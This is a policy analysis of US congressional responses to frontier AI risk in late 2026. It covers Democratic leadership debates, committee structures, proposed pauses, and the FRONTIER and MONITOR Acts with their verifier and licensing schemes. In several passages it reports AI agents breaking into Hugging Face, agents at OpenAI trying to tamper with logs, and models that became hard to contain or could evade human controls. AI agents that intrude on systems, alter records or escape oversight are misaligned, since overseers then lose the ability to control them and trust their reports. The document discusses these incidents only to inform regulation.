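Democratic leaders gave little sign of believing that fear of an AI catastrophe had won them Congress. On the day the shares fell, Chuck Schumer, whom Reuters expected to become Senate majority leader, spoke in Washington about his priorities for the coming year. The only AI priority Reuters reported was protecting consumers from higher energy costs caused by data centers.

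## November and December 2026: Democrats disagree over how far to go

A week after that speech, on 12 November, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland announced that he would challenge Schumer for majority leader, the senator who decides which bills reach the floor. He argued that voters had asked for change and that Democrats needed a new face after Schumer's ten years as their leader. The two men agree on most issues, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026), but Van Hollen tried to set himself apart on AI.

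### AI enters the leadership contest

By 19 November, regulating AI was a key part of Van Hollen's campaign, according to *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* (Popli, 2026). At a press conference that week, Van Hollen said that "the Senate moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of AI risks. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) described the remark as a direct attack on Schumer.

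On the same day, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado, who had just won a second term, wrote to both candidates. In the letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he thanked Schumer for the election result but complained that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI. He said the next leader needed a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" that would support outside evaluation of AI models, reduce the risks of cyberattacks and bioweapons, and set clear rules for holding companies accountable. He also asked for a select committee on AI, and for Congress to "consider banning" recursive self-improvement.

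Van Hollen replied on 22 November with a plan in three steps:

- pass bipartisan AI bills immediately, including one to require independent evaluation of the leading companies' models and practices
- set up a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate to develop further legislation
- have the existing committees watch the industry more closely

The bills in the first step would also protect families from higher electricity costs caused by data centers, fight AI scams, strengthen export controls and make the industry's finances more transparent. Van Hollen went further than Hickenlooper on recursive self-improvement. Giella reports that Van Hollen wanted to ban it by law where it could let AI agents evade kill switches and other human controls.

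Van Hollen's letter said developers should be liable "not just for the products they release" but also for risks from their internal development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen's AI Plan for Running the Senate Names Power Bills* (2026). This was one item in a long list, but it could be important because it would cover internal deployment. Bot Mutiny also points out that the letter had no bill text, cost estimate or penalty. That is normal ten days into a leadership campaign, but it leaves a large gap, because a company could do badly on a mandatory evaluation and still release the model unless the law prohibited it.

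Passing bipartisan bills immediately would also have required senators to have some ready. In late September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that they might not introduce one before the election. Power bills were much easier. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reported that the Senate voted 73 to 25 in early November to begin debate on an energy bill that would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, and that Trump endorsed the bill.

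Schumer's plan was vaguer. A spokesperson told Newsweek that Schumer had been working for months with incoming committee chairs and other Democrats on an ambitious AI agenda, so that the party could "hit the ground running" in January. The laws would deal with risks to national security, workers and consumers "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation". This promised more than Schumer's reported remarks of 5 November. Van Hollen's challenge may have contributed to the change, though earlier in the autumn Schumer had criticized Trump for dismissing concerns about AI safety and had asked the administration to brief senators on its plans for testing frontier models.

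### Schumer wins

Senate Democrats chose Schumer by 38 votes to 12 on 1 December. The ballot was secret, and *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer* (Lee, 2026) attributes the count to Senate sources.

Six current or incoming senators had publicly backed Van Hollen before the vote: Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley, Elissa Slotkin, Abdul El-Sayed, Peggy Flanagan and Troy Jackson. Sanders and El-Sayed had already called for a halt to advanced AI development, and Slotkin did so within a week. There is little reason to think the 38 to 12 vote was a vote against strict AI rules. Some Democrats wanted a younger leader or a better chance of promotion, and progressive groups had wanted Schumer gone for other reasons. Two more senators, Peter Welch and Ed Markey, said afterward they had voted for Van Hollen. In the statements Lee quotes, they mentioned change, living costs and standing up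 to the Trump administration, but not AI.

Schumer's win affects how Democrats are likely to write an AI law, because he had been working through the committee chairs. They would need the same number of Republican votes under any leader. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, which would leave them at least four votes short of ending debate on a bill.

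### Which committee should write the law

Schumer's approach relies on the existing committees, which can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and send bills to the floor, and which have staff who know the subject. In October, Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the commerce committee, released principles for an AI law that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). If she becomes chair in January, she can start without waiting for the Senate to create anything new.

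Van Hollen objected that AI affects every standing committee's work, so under this approach several chairs could delay a single bill or demand changes. The existing committees have also had years to act, and Cantwell chaired hers in 2023 and 2024 without producing a law on frontier models.

Hickenlooper's alternative, a Senate select committee, had support before the election. Ruben Gallego asked for one in September, and Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico had joined him by the end of that month (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Gallego gave the most detail. *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, published by his office, describes a panel with members and leaders from both parties, the power to issue subpoenas, and a duty to recommend legislation. The committee would study jobs, children, elections and energy as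 well as national security.

If the new panel could only make recommendations, the existing committees would stay in control, but the Senate could let it send bills to the floor, as its select committee on intelligence already can. Gallego also demanded bipartisan leadership. If a Republican co-chair had to approve subpoenas, Democrats would lose some of the freedom to investigate that they had just won in the election. But companies and Republican voters would find it harder to dismiss the findings of a panel that both parties ran. Hickenlooper wanted his version to "complement" the other committees, seemingly to avoid a fight over jurisdiction.

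In a post on 7 December, Slotkin (2026) called for something much stronger, a joint committee of both houses "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law by itself, so she presumably means the power to write bills and send them to the House and Senate for a vote. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946.

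That committee had nine members from each house and, unlike today's joint committees, could send bills to both floors. It handled nearly all legislation on atomic energy and oversaw its civilian and military uses. A similar committee for AI would stop bills from being passed from one committee to another, and the House and Senate would start from the same text.

The comparison is less encouraging in other ways. In 1946 the federal government owned nearly all of the country's nuclear technology, and the law that created the atomic energy committee also created an agency to run that technology under the committee's oversight. Private companies own frontier models, and no federal agency has similar control over them. The atomic energy committee also championed nuclear power, and critics accused it of promoting the industry it was supposed to watch. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its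 work among other committees. Members who spent years learning about AI from a few companies might come to depend on them in the same way.

Both houses would have to agree to create a joint committee, and if it had exclusive power over AI bills, the existing chairs would have to give up theirs, which they have good reason to refuse. In the House, Zoe Lofgren and Frank Pallone are in line to lead two of the committees that would lose the most. MPR News reports that some senators held back public support for Schumer while they negotiated for committee seats and leadership posts, which suggests how much these positions matter to them. Van Hollen's joint committee might meet less resistance, because he would have kept the existing committees and given them more oversight work.

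The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* that a joint panel is the best way to get action on the danger of AI systems automating AI research, a threat it calls significant and urgent. But if Congress has only months to act, it may not want to spend the first of them choosing members and hiring staff. Democrats could avoid the delay by letting Cantwell's committee write a first bill while a new panel investigates. A select committee like Hickenlooper's would allow that, but Slotkin's would not if it took over the subject entirely.

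### The fears inside OpenAI and Anthropic

On 24 November, a week before the leadership vote, Axios reported that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. The report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), drew on more than two dozen sources, who said the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. These models are far more capable than anything the public can use. Even in internal tests, they have become harder, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control, according to a summary of the report, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal 2026).

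Staff at the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited set of customers, or stop training more powerful models. Some thought the problem was technical and that researchers could fix it, but researchers had not yet found a reliable fix.

Axios had a lot of sources, more than two dozen, and they described debates at two rival companies, so a quarrel inside one company can't easily explain the report. But Axios described them as familiar with the debates, and they may not have run the tests themselves. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so the report can't show how common the worry is. Nobody outside the companies can examine the unreleased models to settle the matter, which is a good argument for giving outsiders access whether or not the employees are right.

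OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and acknowledged that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a rule against releasing it would have prevented very little.

Mills (2026) reported in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* that several senators reacted within a day or so. Mark Kelly compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked for "safeguards and independent examiners in these companies, now". This was a considerable change of emphasis from his earlier proposals, which had been mostly about workers. Van Hollen said Congress had to act, and Sanders called for a halt.

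Brian Schatz of Hawaii objected most strongly to the timing, saying it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until 2027 when the risks were imminent. Republicans still controlled both houses, so Democrats couldn't deliver what he wanted by themselves. But his complaint also applied to his own party, since Schumer's plan wasn't due until January. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, another possible presidential candidate, set out his own ideas for regulation the same day and said that voters hated AI because they feared losing control.

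### What the calls to stop would stop

Kelly's examiners could work inside a company while it kept building stronger models, but Sanders, Slotkin and, more tentatively, Hickenlooper have proposed stopping some of the building.

| Senator | What would stop | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Hickenlooper (for Congress to consider) | AI systems improving AI systems | Research on stronger models by people |
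| Sanders | Development of advanced AI, and any attempt to build superintelligence | Use of existing models |
| Slotkin | Development of the most advanced models, construction of new data centers, sales of powerful chips to China | Use of existing models and data centers |

**Hickenlooper's ban** is the narrowest. In his letter, he says it is meant to prevent AI from "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control" it, but he does not define the ban or say how long it would last or how it would be enforced. Three days earlier, he had sounded even less certain, telling Fortune, "Maybe we don't need recursive learning, unlimited," which could mean a limit rather than a ban. Gioino connects Hickenlooper's worry with a September paper by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warned that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion",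 in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Alan Chan, a lead coauthor, said adequate safety mechanisms did not exist.

Hickenlooper's ban would leave companies free to compete as long as people did the research, but it would be as hard to define as Wiener's block. Van Hollen's wording would prohibit less but might be even harder to apply, because an inspector would have to judge whether a particular kind of self-improvement could help an AI agent escape its controls.

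**Sanders's pause** would cover advanced AI in general. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, and creating a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). After the election, Sanders declared AI a national emergency and asked Congress for both the pause and the ban, Newsweek reports.

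Under a ban on superintelligence, companies could keep improving their models until they reached it, and they might not know beforehand which training run would get them there. A pause would stop them well before that point, but it would also stop work on models that might turn out to be harmless. Sanders's demand that Congress "pause advanced AI development NOW" has no end date or designated enforcer, though his proposed department would be an obvious choice to enforce it if Congress created it first. His data center bill is more specific about when its halt would end.

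**Slotkin's pause** attracted attention because she had worked in national security at the CIA and the Pentagon before entering Congress and isn't usually on the left of her party. In an interview on 6 December, she called for all three parts of the pause to start immediately and said the matter was urgent for national security (Popli, 7 December 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

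Each part would need a different kind of enforcement. The administration could tighten chip sales under its existing export powers. Stopping construction would take a new law, but inspectors could easily find a building site the size of an airport. Stopping the development of models would take both a law and a way to monitor what companies do on the computers they already own. A bill would also have to set the length of the pause. Slotkin's joint committee might write the bill, but then the "immediate" pause would have to wait until Congress had set up the committee.

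The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from the same period, takes a middle position by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

### China

Hickenlooper himself gives the main reason for not stopping. He wants American frontier AI to be "the best in the world", because he thinks it could dominate the globe, and he told Fortune it was good that the companies were pushing as fast as they could. If AI is that powerful, a country that stops while its rival continues takes a serious risk. Even his narrow ban carries this risk, because if AI systems can do research much faster than people, a country that forbids them to do it could fall behind one that doesn't.

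Slotkin's proposed answer is to deny China the chips while American companies wait. That would help only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American chips, and the Nvidia scandal has shown how easily some of those chips reach China despite the rules. China can also make its own chips, though a shortage of good ones would slow it down.

Other Democrats would rather have an agreement with China. Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate formal guardrails and global standards for frontier AI with Xi Jinping, China's president, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They asked for rules on how both countries develop, test and use the models, which is less than a pause. An agreement would answer the objection much better than chip controls, but it could take years, and supporters of a pause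 want it now. The US would have to either stop first and hope that China followed, or accept the danger while it waited for China.

Advocates can also reply that a model its own maker can't control is no use against China, and that winning a race to build it would be worse than losing time. This is persuasive if loss of control is the main danger, but a model could also be obedient and very good at cyberattacks, and then it would matter a lot which country had it. The strength of the China objection therefore depends on how likely the strongest models are to escape control, which is what the employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are arguing about. It also depends on the length of the pause. Six months would give up much less than five years, so advocates would have an easier case if they said how long they wanted the pause to last.

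### Checking that companies had stopped

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so a regulator with access to data centers could probably detect a large training run. It would be much harder to tell what the run was for. Companies use the same chips to serve customers, and they can improve an existing model by training it a little further or giving it better tools. A pause could use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from California's law, but developers would then have a strong reason to make models trained just below it more capable.

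OpenAI and Anthropic had every log of the summer's incidents and still noticed them late, so an inspector who visited once a quarter would probably have missed them. Kelly's examiners would have a better chance if they worked on site and could read internal records. Van Hollen's evaluators would too, because he wanted them to examine a company's practices as well as its models. Enforcing a pause would require something like these measures, though neither senator proposed them for that purpose. Without inspectors, Congress would be relying on the companies' word and on employees willing to report a violation.

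Checking China would be even harder. Satellite images can reveal large data centers but not what runs in them, and China would be unlikely to admit American inspectors unless the United States admitted Chinese ones.

### Who would end a pause

Congress could write an end date into the law, and the pause would then expire unless a new majority renewed it. Or it could make the pause last until a later law ended it, as Sanders's data center bill does. The choice matters because 41 senators can block a bill. They could let a pause with an end date expire while the models were still dangerous, or keep an open-ended pause going long after researchers had solved the problem.

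A regulator could respond to new evidence more quickly, but until January 2029 it would answer to Trump, whose appointees could lift the pause within a week of its start. Democrats could make the regulator independent, but that could lead to a court fight over whether the president may fire its leaders.

Any of these arrangements also needs a test for when to resume. "When the models are safe" is not a workable test, because the researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether the control problem can be fixed. Some of the work to fix it may require experiments on models at least as strong as the ones that worry them. A complete halt would prevent those experiments, so it might last longer than a pause that let supervised safety work continue. Wiener's cap on compute would allow that work.

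## The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts: outside testing and licences

Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would let companies keep building stronger AI models, but outsiders would examine the models and the government could block the dangerous ones. Trahan released a summary of her new version on 19 November 2026, and Schiff introduced his bill on 3 December. The main difference is that if the government did nothing, a company could release its model under Trahan's bill but not under Schiff's.

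### The coalition's three demands

In September, senators of both parties were negotiating a bill that would give AI companies a *duty of care*, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. The bill would let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 16 September, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about what any such law should contain. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published the letter, which made three demands:

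- The government, rather than the companies, must be able to set binding safety standards.
- Independent evaluators must examine advanced models, and how companies develop them, before companies release the models or use them internally.
- Federal law must set a floor and leave states free to go further.

The signers, who called these measures the minimum, included AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They left open what the standards should be, which is harder for such different groups to agree on than who should set them.

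Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, objecting that nobody yet had reliable tests for AI safety. The coalition's first demand mostly avoids that problem, because an agency with the power to set standards could start with what researchers already know how to test and add to it later. But the usefulness of that power would depend on the official who held it, who would at first work for Trump.

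### What changed in November

The July version of the FRONTIER Act met only one of the three demands, independent evaluation, and only for the largest developers. It let companies write most of their own safety rules, and it overrode state frontier safety laws. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

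Trahan's new version drops the override. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it sets a federal floor and adds recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan summarised each section and promised the full text later.

The new category fixes a real problem with the July definition. In the text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July, a catastrophic risk meant a foreseeable risk of a single incident that met SB 53's threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. In that incident, a model also had to do one of the following:

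- give help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that was not publicly available
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

AI systems that do AI research don't fit this definition well. They could work for months without hurting anyone, and any harm might come from a model several generations later. Because self-improvement now has its own category, companies would presumably have to cover it in their safety frameworks and outside verifiers would have to look for it. That is much less than the ban Hickenlooper asked Congress to consider, because a company could promise to watch for signs of dangerous self-improvement and carry on automating its research.

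Pressure to strengthen the bill had begun before the election. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the July sponsors, asked for a September *markup*, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

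Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill, has not formally signed on to the new one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan has said they are still talking. The most likely obstacle is state law. In the original bargain, Democrats got federal safety rules and Republicans got a single national standard in place of several state ones. Trahan's revision keeps the rules but drops the single standard. Obernolte may also see little reason to sign on to a Democratic rewrite a few weeks before the bill lapses.

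### Who would have to comply

The revised bill still relies on independent verification organizations. The July text details how its sponsors meant them to work and whom they would check.

A company becomes a frontier developer under that text as soon as it starts training a model above the computing threshold. The computing total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. The Commerce Department's new under secretary for AI security would receive the incident reports and keep a public register of the larger developers. These developers would also have to disclose who ultimately owns them, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

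The stricter duties depend on revenue as well as spending, which leaves a large gap. A company could spend $20 billion of its investors' money on a model that it uses only for its own research. If it sold almost nothing, it would never enter the higher tiers, so it would need no safety framework or auditor. It also wouldn't have to publish a report on the model, because that duty begins when a developer makes the model available to others. It would still have to report serious incidents, but outsiders would be unable to notice them.

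Such a company is plausible. The LessWrong post mentions Safe Superintelligence, an AI developer worth $32 billion whose website has about 320 words. A company that wanted to build superintelligence without first selling products could be among the most dangerous, yet the July bill would have required less of it than of a company with a popular chatbot. Trahan could fix this by applying the stricter requirements to any company with either high revenue or high spending.

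### How an organization becomes a verifier

Under the July text, an organization that wants to verify AI developers applies to the under secretary for a licence and submits a plan. The plan describes the tests and measurements the organization will use, how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The plan also names any subcontractors and gives the qualifications of the people who will do the work. The under secretary can ask expert panels for advice before granting or revoking a licence.

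A licensed verifier hired by a very large developer assesses the developer's safety framework, how it makes decisions, and how it monitors and responds to risks. This is broader than testing a model. For example, a verifier with access to OpenAI's records might have questioned its staff's decision in June to let a suspicious test run, which an outsider could not have discovered by testing the models alone.

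Before granting a licence, the under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate. Adequate means the plan will ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Read literally, this condition is almost impossible to meet, since frontier developers can't ensure this themselves.

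A strict under secretary might therefore license nobody, and developers would never have to hire a verifier, because that duty takes effect only after the government grants a first licence. An administration that disliked the law could stop its most important part by finding every application inadequate. A lenient under secretary would have to ignore the word "ensure", and the licence would guarantee much less than the bill promises. Congress could avoid both problems by asking for the best methods available and setting a fixed date by which developers must have a verifier. If no private body qualified in time, the government could do the work itself.

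Supporters see a market of competing verifiers as an advantage. Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, welcomed the July bill as the most complete federal framework for it so far. Private verifiers could pay specialists more than the government does, and different verifiers could try different methods. But the AI companies would be the customers, so competition would improve verification in the ways those companies want.

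### Who pays the verifier

Financial auditors have the same problem. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may lose a client. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001, while also earning large consulting fees from it.

The July text contains several protections against this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding sources and check their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. For the simpler yearly audit, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay for the audit. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers remained independent of the AI industry, according to the July *Section-by-Section Summary* from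 the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

The strongest protection is that the under secretary must revoke an organization's licence if models it has verified turn out not to be acceptably safe. The organization can keep its licence only by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. A verifier that ignores a problem to please a client therefore risks its whole business.

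This would help, but less than it seems. A verifier might collect fees for years while approving careless companies before anything went wrong, and if the first failure were a pandemic, losing the licence would be a trivial punishment. The rule also gives verifiers a reason to recommend as many corrections as possible, so that whatever goes wrong is on their list. A developer that received 300 recommendations might not know which ones mattered.

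Germer (2026), writing for accountants in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the July bill a meaningful step but argued that oversight would begin too late. Germer wanted truly independent verification and records that companies make as events happen. A company that writes down its reasons for a release only after something goes wrong can make a careless decision look careful. At OpenAI, AI agents tried to tamper with logs, so verifiers would need records that neither the company nor its models could change later.

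Congress could also have the under secretary, rather than the developer, choose each company's verifier and pay it from a fee on the whole industry, so that a strict verifier would not lose work. This would give the Commerce Department more power over the results, which is a drawback if the department itself wants lenient ones. Either way, few people understand frontier models well enough to verify them, and many of those who do have worked for the companies they would check, or would like to.

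### From a finding to an order

If a verifier finds a weakness, it prescribes a correction. The July text left the under secretary to write rules on when corrective action would be mandatory. It also protected the licence of a verifier whose client refused to make a correction, a clear sign that some refusals were expected.

The government can restrict the model itself only if the catastrophic risk is "present or impending". The commerce secretary must first warn the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. Each order must state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The secretary must lift the order once the company meets those conditions or the danger passes. The company can ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress receives a copy of every order.

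These steps make it harder for an administration to use the law against a company it dislikes. They also mean that a verifier can report many problems that the secretary can't act on. For example, a verifier might find that a company couldn't tell whether its agents had left a test environment. That would be a serious weakness, and OpenAI was in roughly that position in early July. But the secretary couldn't use emergency powers, because nobody could show that a catastrophe was impending. If the secretary had to wait until the danger was plainly impending, an order might come too late.

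The July bill's daily fines could cost a company up to $365 million over a year for a single ordinary violation. A top-tier company, which has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, could afford that for some time. The fines would still matter because several violations would add up and the public would hear about them.

State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and to seek the fines themselves. California could then enforce the federal law even if Trump's Justice Department chose not to, as long as the reports contained enough evidence for a case. But the states could not issue the emergency orders, so only a member of Trump's cabinet would have the power to stop a dangerous model.

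### Standards that do not bind

Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the frontier AI bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Such standards are the coalition's first demand, which Trahan has not met.

The July bill did require the under secretary to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. As under SB 53, a framework would have to explain, for example, what level of risk the company regards as too high and how it tests for that level. The company would choose both the level and the tests. Two developers could therefore both meet the requirement to state a level, even if one would stop when a model gave a novice any real help with a pathogen and the other only when the model could guide the novice through the whole process.

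The verifier is supposed to catch the weaker one when it weighs the model's benefits against its risks, using methods from the verifier's own plan. Two verifiers could follow their plans correctly and still disagree about the same model. In practice, private organizations would decide how safe a model must be, and the government would influence them only through their licences.

A reasonable argument for letting verifiers choose the tests is that they can change them as the models change. A rule that names particular tests can be out of date within months, and a company that passes them can say it has done all the law requires. But the coalition asked Congress for an agency with the power to set standards, not for tests written into law. That agency could revise its standards, or could set only a limit on the risk and leave the testing to specialists. Without such a limit, a company that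 wants to take a large risk mainly needs to find a verifier that agrees with it.

### Anthropic's draft

In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft of a federal AI law among members of Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October. Safety advocates expected a strong bill because Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in 2025 and had warned in September that the industry needed to slow down. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than July's FRONTIER Act, which Congress had received before most of the summer's incidents became public.

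| Question | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the outside evaluators? | The Commerce Department | They certify themselves |
| Who can block a dangerous model? | The commerce secretary, with court review afterward | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks it to |
| Can the department tighten the rules for evaluators? | Yes | No |
| What happens to state frontier safety laws? | The federal law overrides them | The same, and states may not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

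Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Evaluators would face the same pressure under the FRONTIER Act, but the government would decide who may enter the market and could remove anyone who does the job badly. Under Anthropic's draft, a firm with no experience could declare itself qualified, and a developer could hire it.

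The court procedure drew the angriest criticism. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind the September letter, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from *not* blocking it. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law, because it would also keep states from acting.

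Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved. Hashim describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch", and an official who can block a model on his own authority can also use that power to punish a political enemy. Democrats who have spent two years accusing Trump of misusing federal agencies should take that risk seriously. But the July FRONTIER Act already offered companies a hearing and court review after an order. In an emergency, waiting for a judge before issuing the order could take too long. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so within four days, and a judge who may not rely on the experts could need longer than that to understand the evidence.

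The draft was better than the July bill in some ways. Hashim writes that it had good rules on companies' security, and it dealt with models that escape containment and with the automation of AI research. Trahan has since added the automation of AI research to the November version of the FRONTIER Act. But the draft was unusually rigid, because the department could never set a standard for what counts as a safe model. The draft also overrode state laws, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. This rigidity was hard to reconcile with the views of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

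After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said that the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. The leaked draft did not meet the demands in the coalition's letter on government standards or state law. It did require outside evaluation, but only a weak form, because evaluators would certify themselves.

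### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill, at the other end of the range, would create a licensing system for advanced models, Hashim and colleagues report. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run it, independent verification organizations would do the evaluations, and states could keep stricter laws.

Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff 2026), that he liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to require them at every company, not only those that agreed. The monitors would check that companies "properly and safely pace new developments", which goes beyond testing finished models. He also wrote that regulation should not "lock in monopolies, bypass important state laws" or give companies broad exemptions.

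A licence would have a recent precedent. When OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6 in the summer, the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI gave the government their names. On 8 July, Axios reported that the Trump administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concluded that government approval had become the practice for frontier models, and Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize that practice.

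Two days after that report, agents began breaking into Hugging Face, and some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can pass a review and still behave dangerously under other conditions, so a regulator would also need the power to withdraw an approval and a way to find out when it should. One case isn't enough to conclude that licensing doesn't work, especially as the administration's review was informal and OpenAI was running the agents in a hacking test rather than serving customers.

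### Who has to prove what

The FRONTIER Act requires the government to show that a model is dangerous, while a licence makes the company wait until the regulator is satisfied. American drug law uses both approaches. A company may generally begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it files its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

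The choice matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, as is usual with a new frontier model. In such cases an emergency power favors release, while a licence favors waiting. The licence looks better if the danger could kill thousands of people and waiting means losing a few months of sales. It looks worse if the model would help researchers find medicines, or help defenders repair software before someone uses another model to attack it.

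A licensing law also has to define how much risk is too much. If a company had to prove that its model could never cause a catastrophe, no company could get a licence, but a looser test would leave the regulator to weigh risks that nobody can measure well. Deadlines are just as important. If models are approved automatically when the regulator misses a deadline, an agency with too few experts will approve models it hasn't examined. Without a deadline, the same agency could keep harmless models off the market for a year, and companies would need a way to challenge the delay in court.

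The obvious way for an administration to abuse a licensing system is to deliberately delay a company it dislikes by asking for more information. By contrast, to block a model under the July FRONTIER Act, Trump's commerce secretary would have had to make and defend a written finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Clear deadlines and quick appeals would limit delays under a licensing system, though judges are usually reluctant to order an agency to declare something safe.

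If verifiers did the evaluations, their independence would matter even more. An unfavourable report under the FRONTIER Act could lead to corrections or, rarely, an emergency order. Under the MONITOR Act, it could keep a product worth billions of dollars off the market, so the developer would have a much stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier. But the regulator would see reports on many models before deciding, and could learn which verifiers never found anything wrong.

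### Licences and small companies

Licensing often protects the companies that already have licences. OpenAI or Google can keep a department for dealing with regulators, and a three-month wait delays only one of their many launches. A start-up with a single model might run out of money while it waited. The large companies also know the officials and the verifiers, and they can push for requirements that suit the way they already work.

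This objection is weak for now, because training a frontier model costs so much that no small company does it. A business that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run can pay for an evaluation. The objection will get stronger if Congress fixes the threshold at a certain amount of computing, because computing gets cheaper and smaller companies will eventually reach it. For this reason, the July FRONTIER Act let the under secretary raise its threshold after a review, which had to happen at least every two years. But raising the threshold could exempt a company whose model is as dangerous as last year's best, even though it cost less to train.

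A better way to protect small companies would be to start with a short, cheap test of what a model can do. The test could show that most models are far from any dangerous ability, and only the rest would need a full evaluation. The regulator could also use large companies' fees to pay for small companies' evaluations. Either approach would fit Schiff's stated wish to avoid monopolies.

A cautious regulator would demand much more evidence before approving an open model than one that stays on its developer's servers. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't take them back, so the regulator could not correct a mistaken approval. That caution is sensible for safety, but it would probably mean fewer powerful open models. One of the main complaints against SB 1047 in 2024 was that it would have this effect.

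### The rest of Schiff's package

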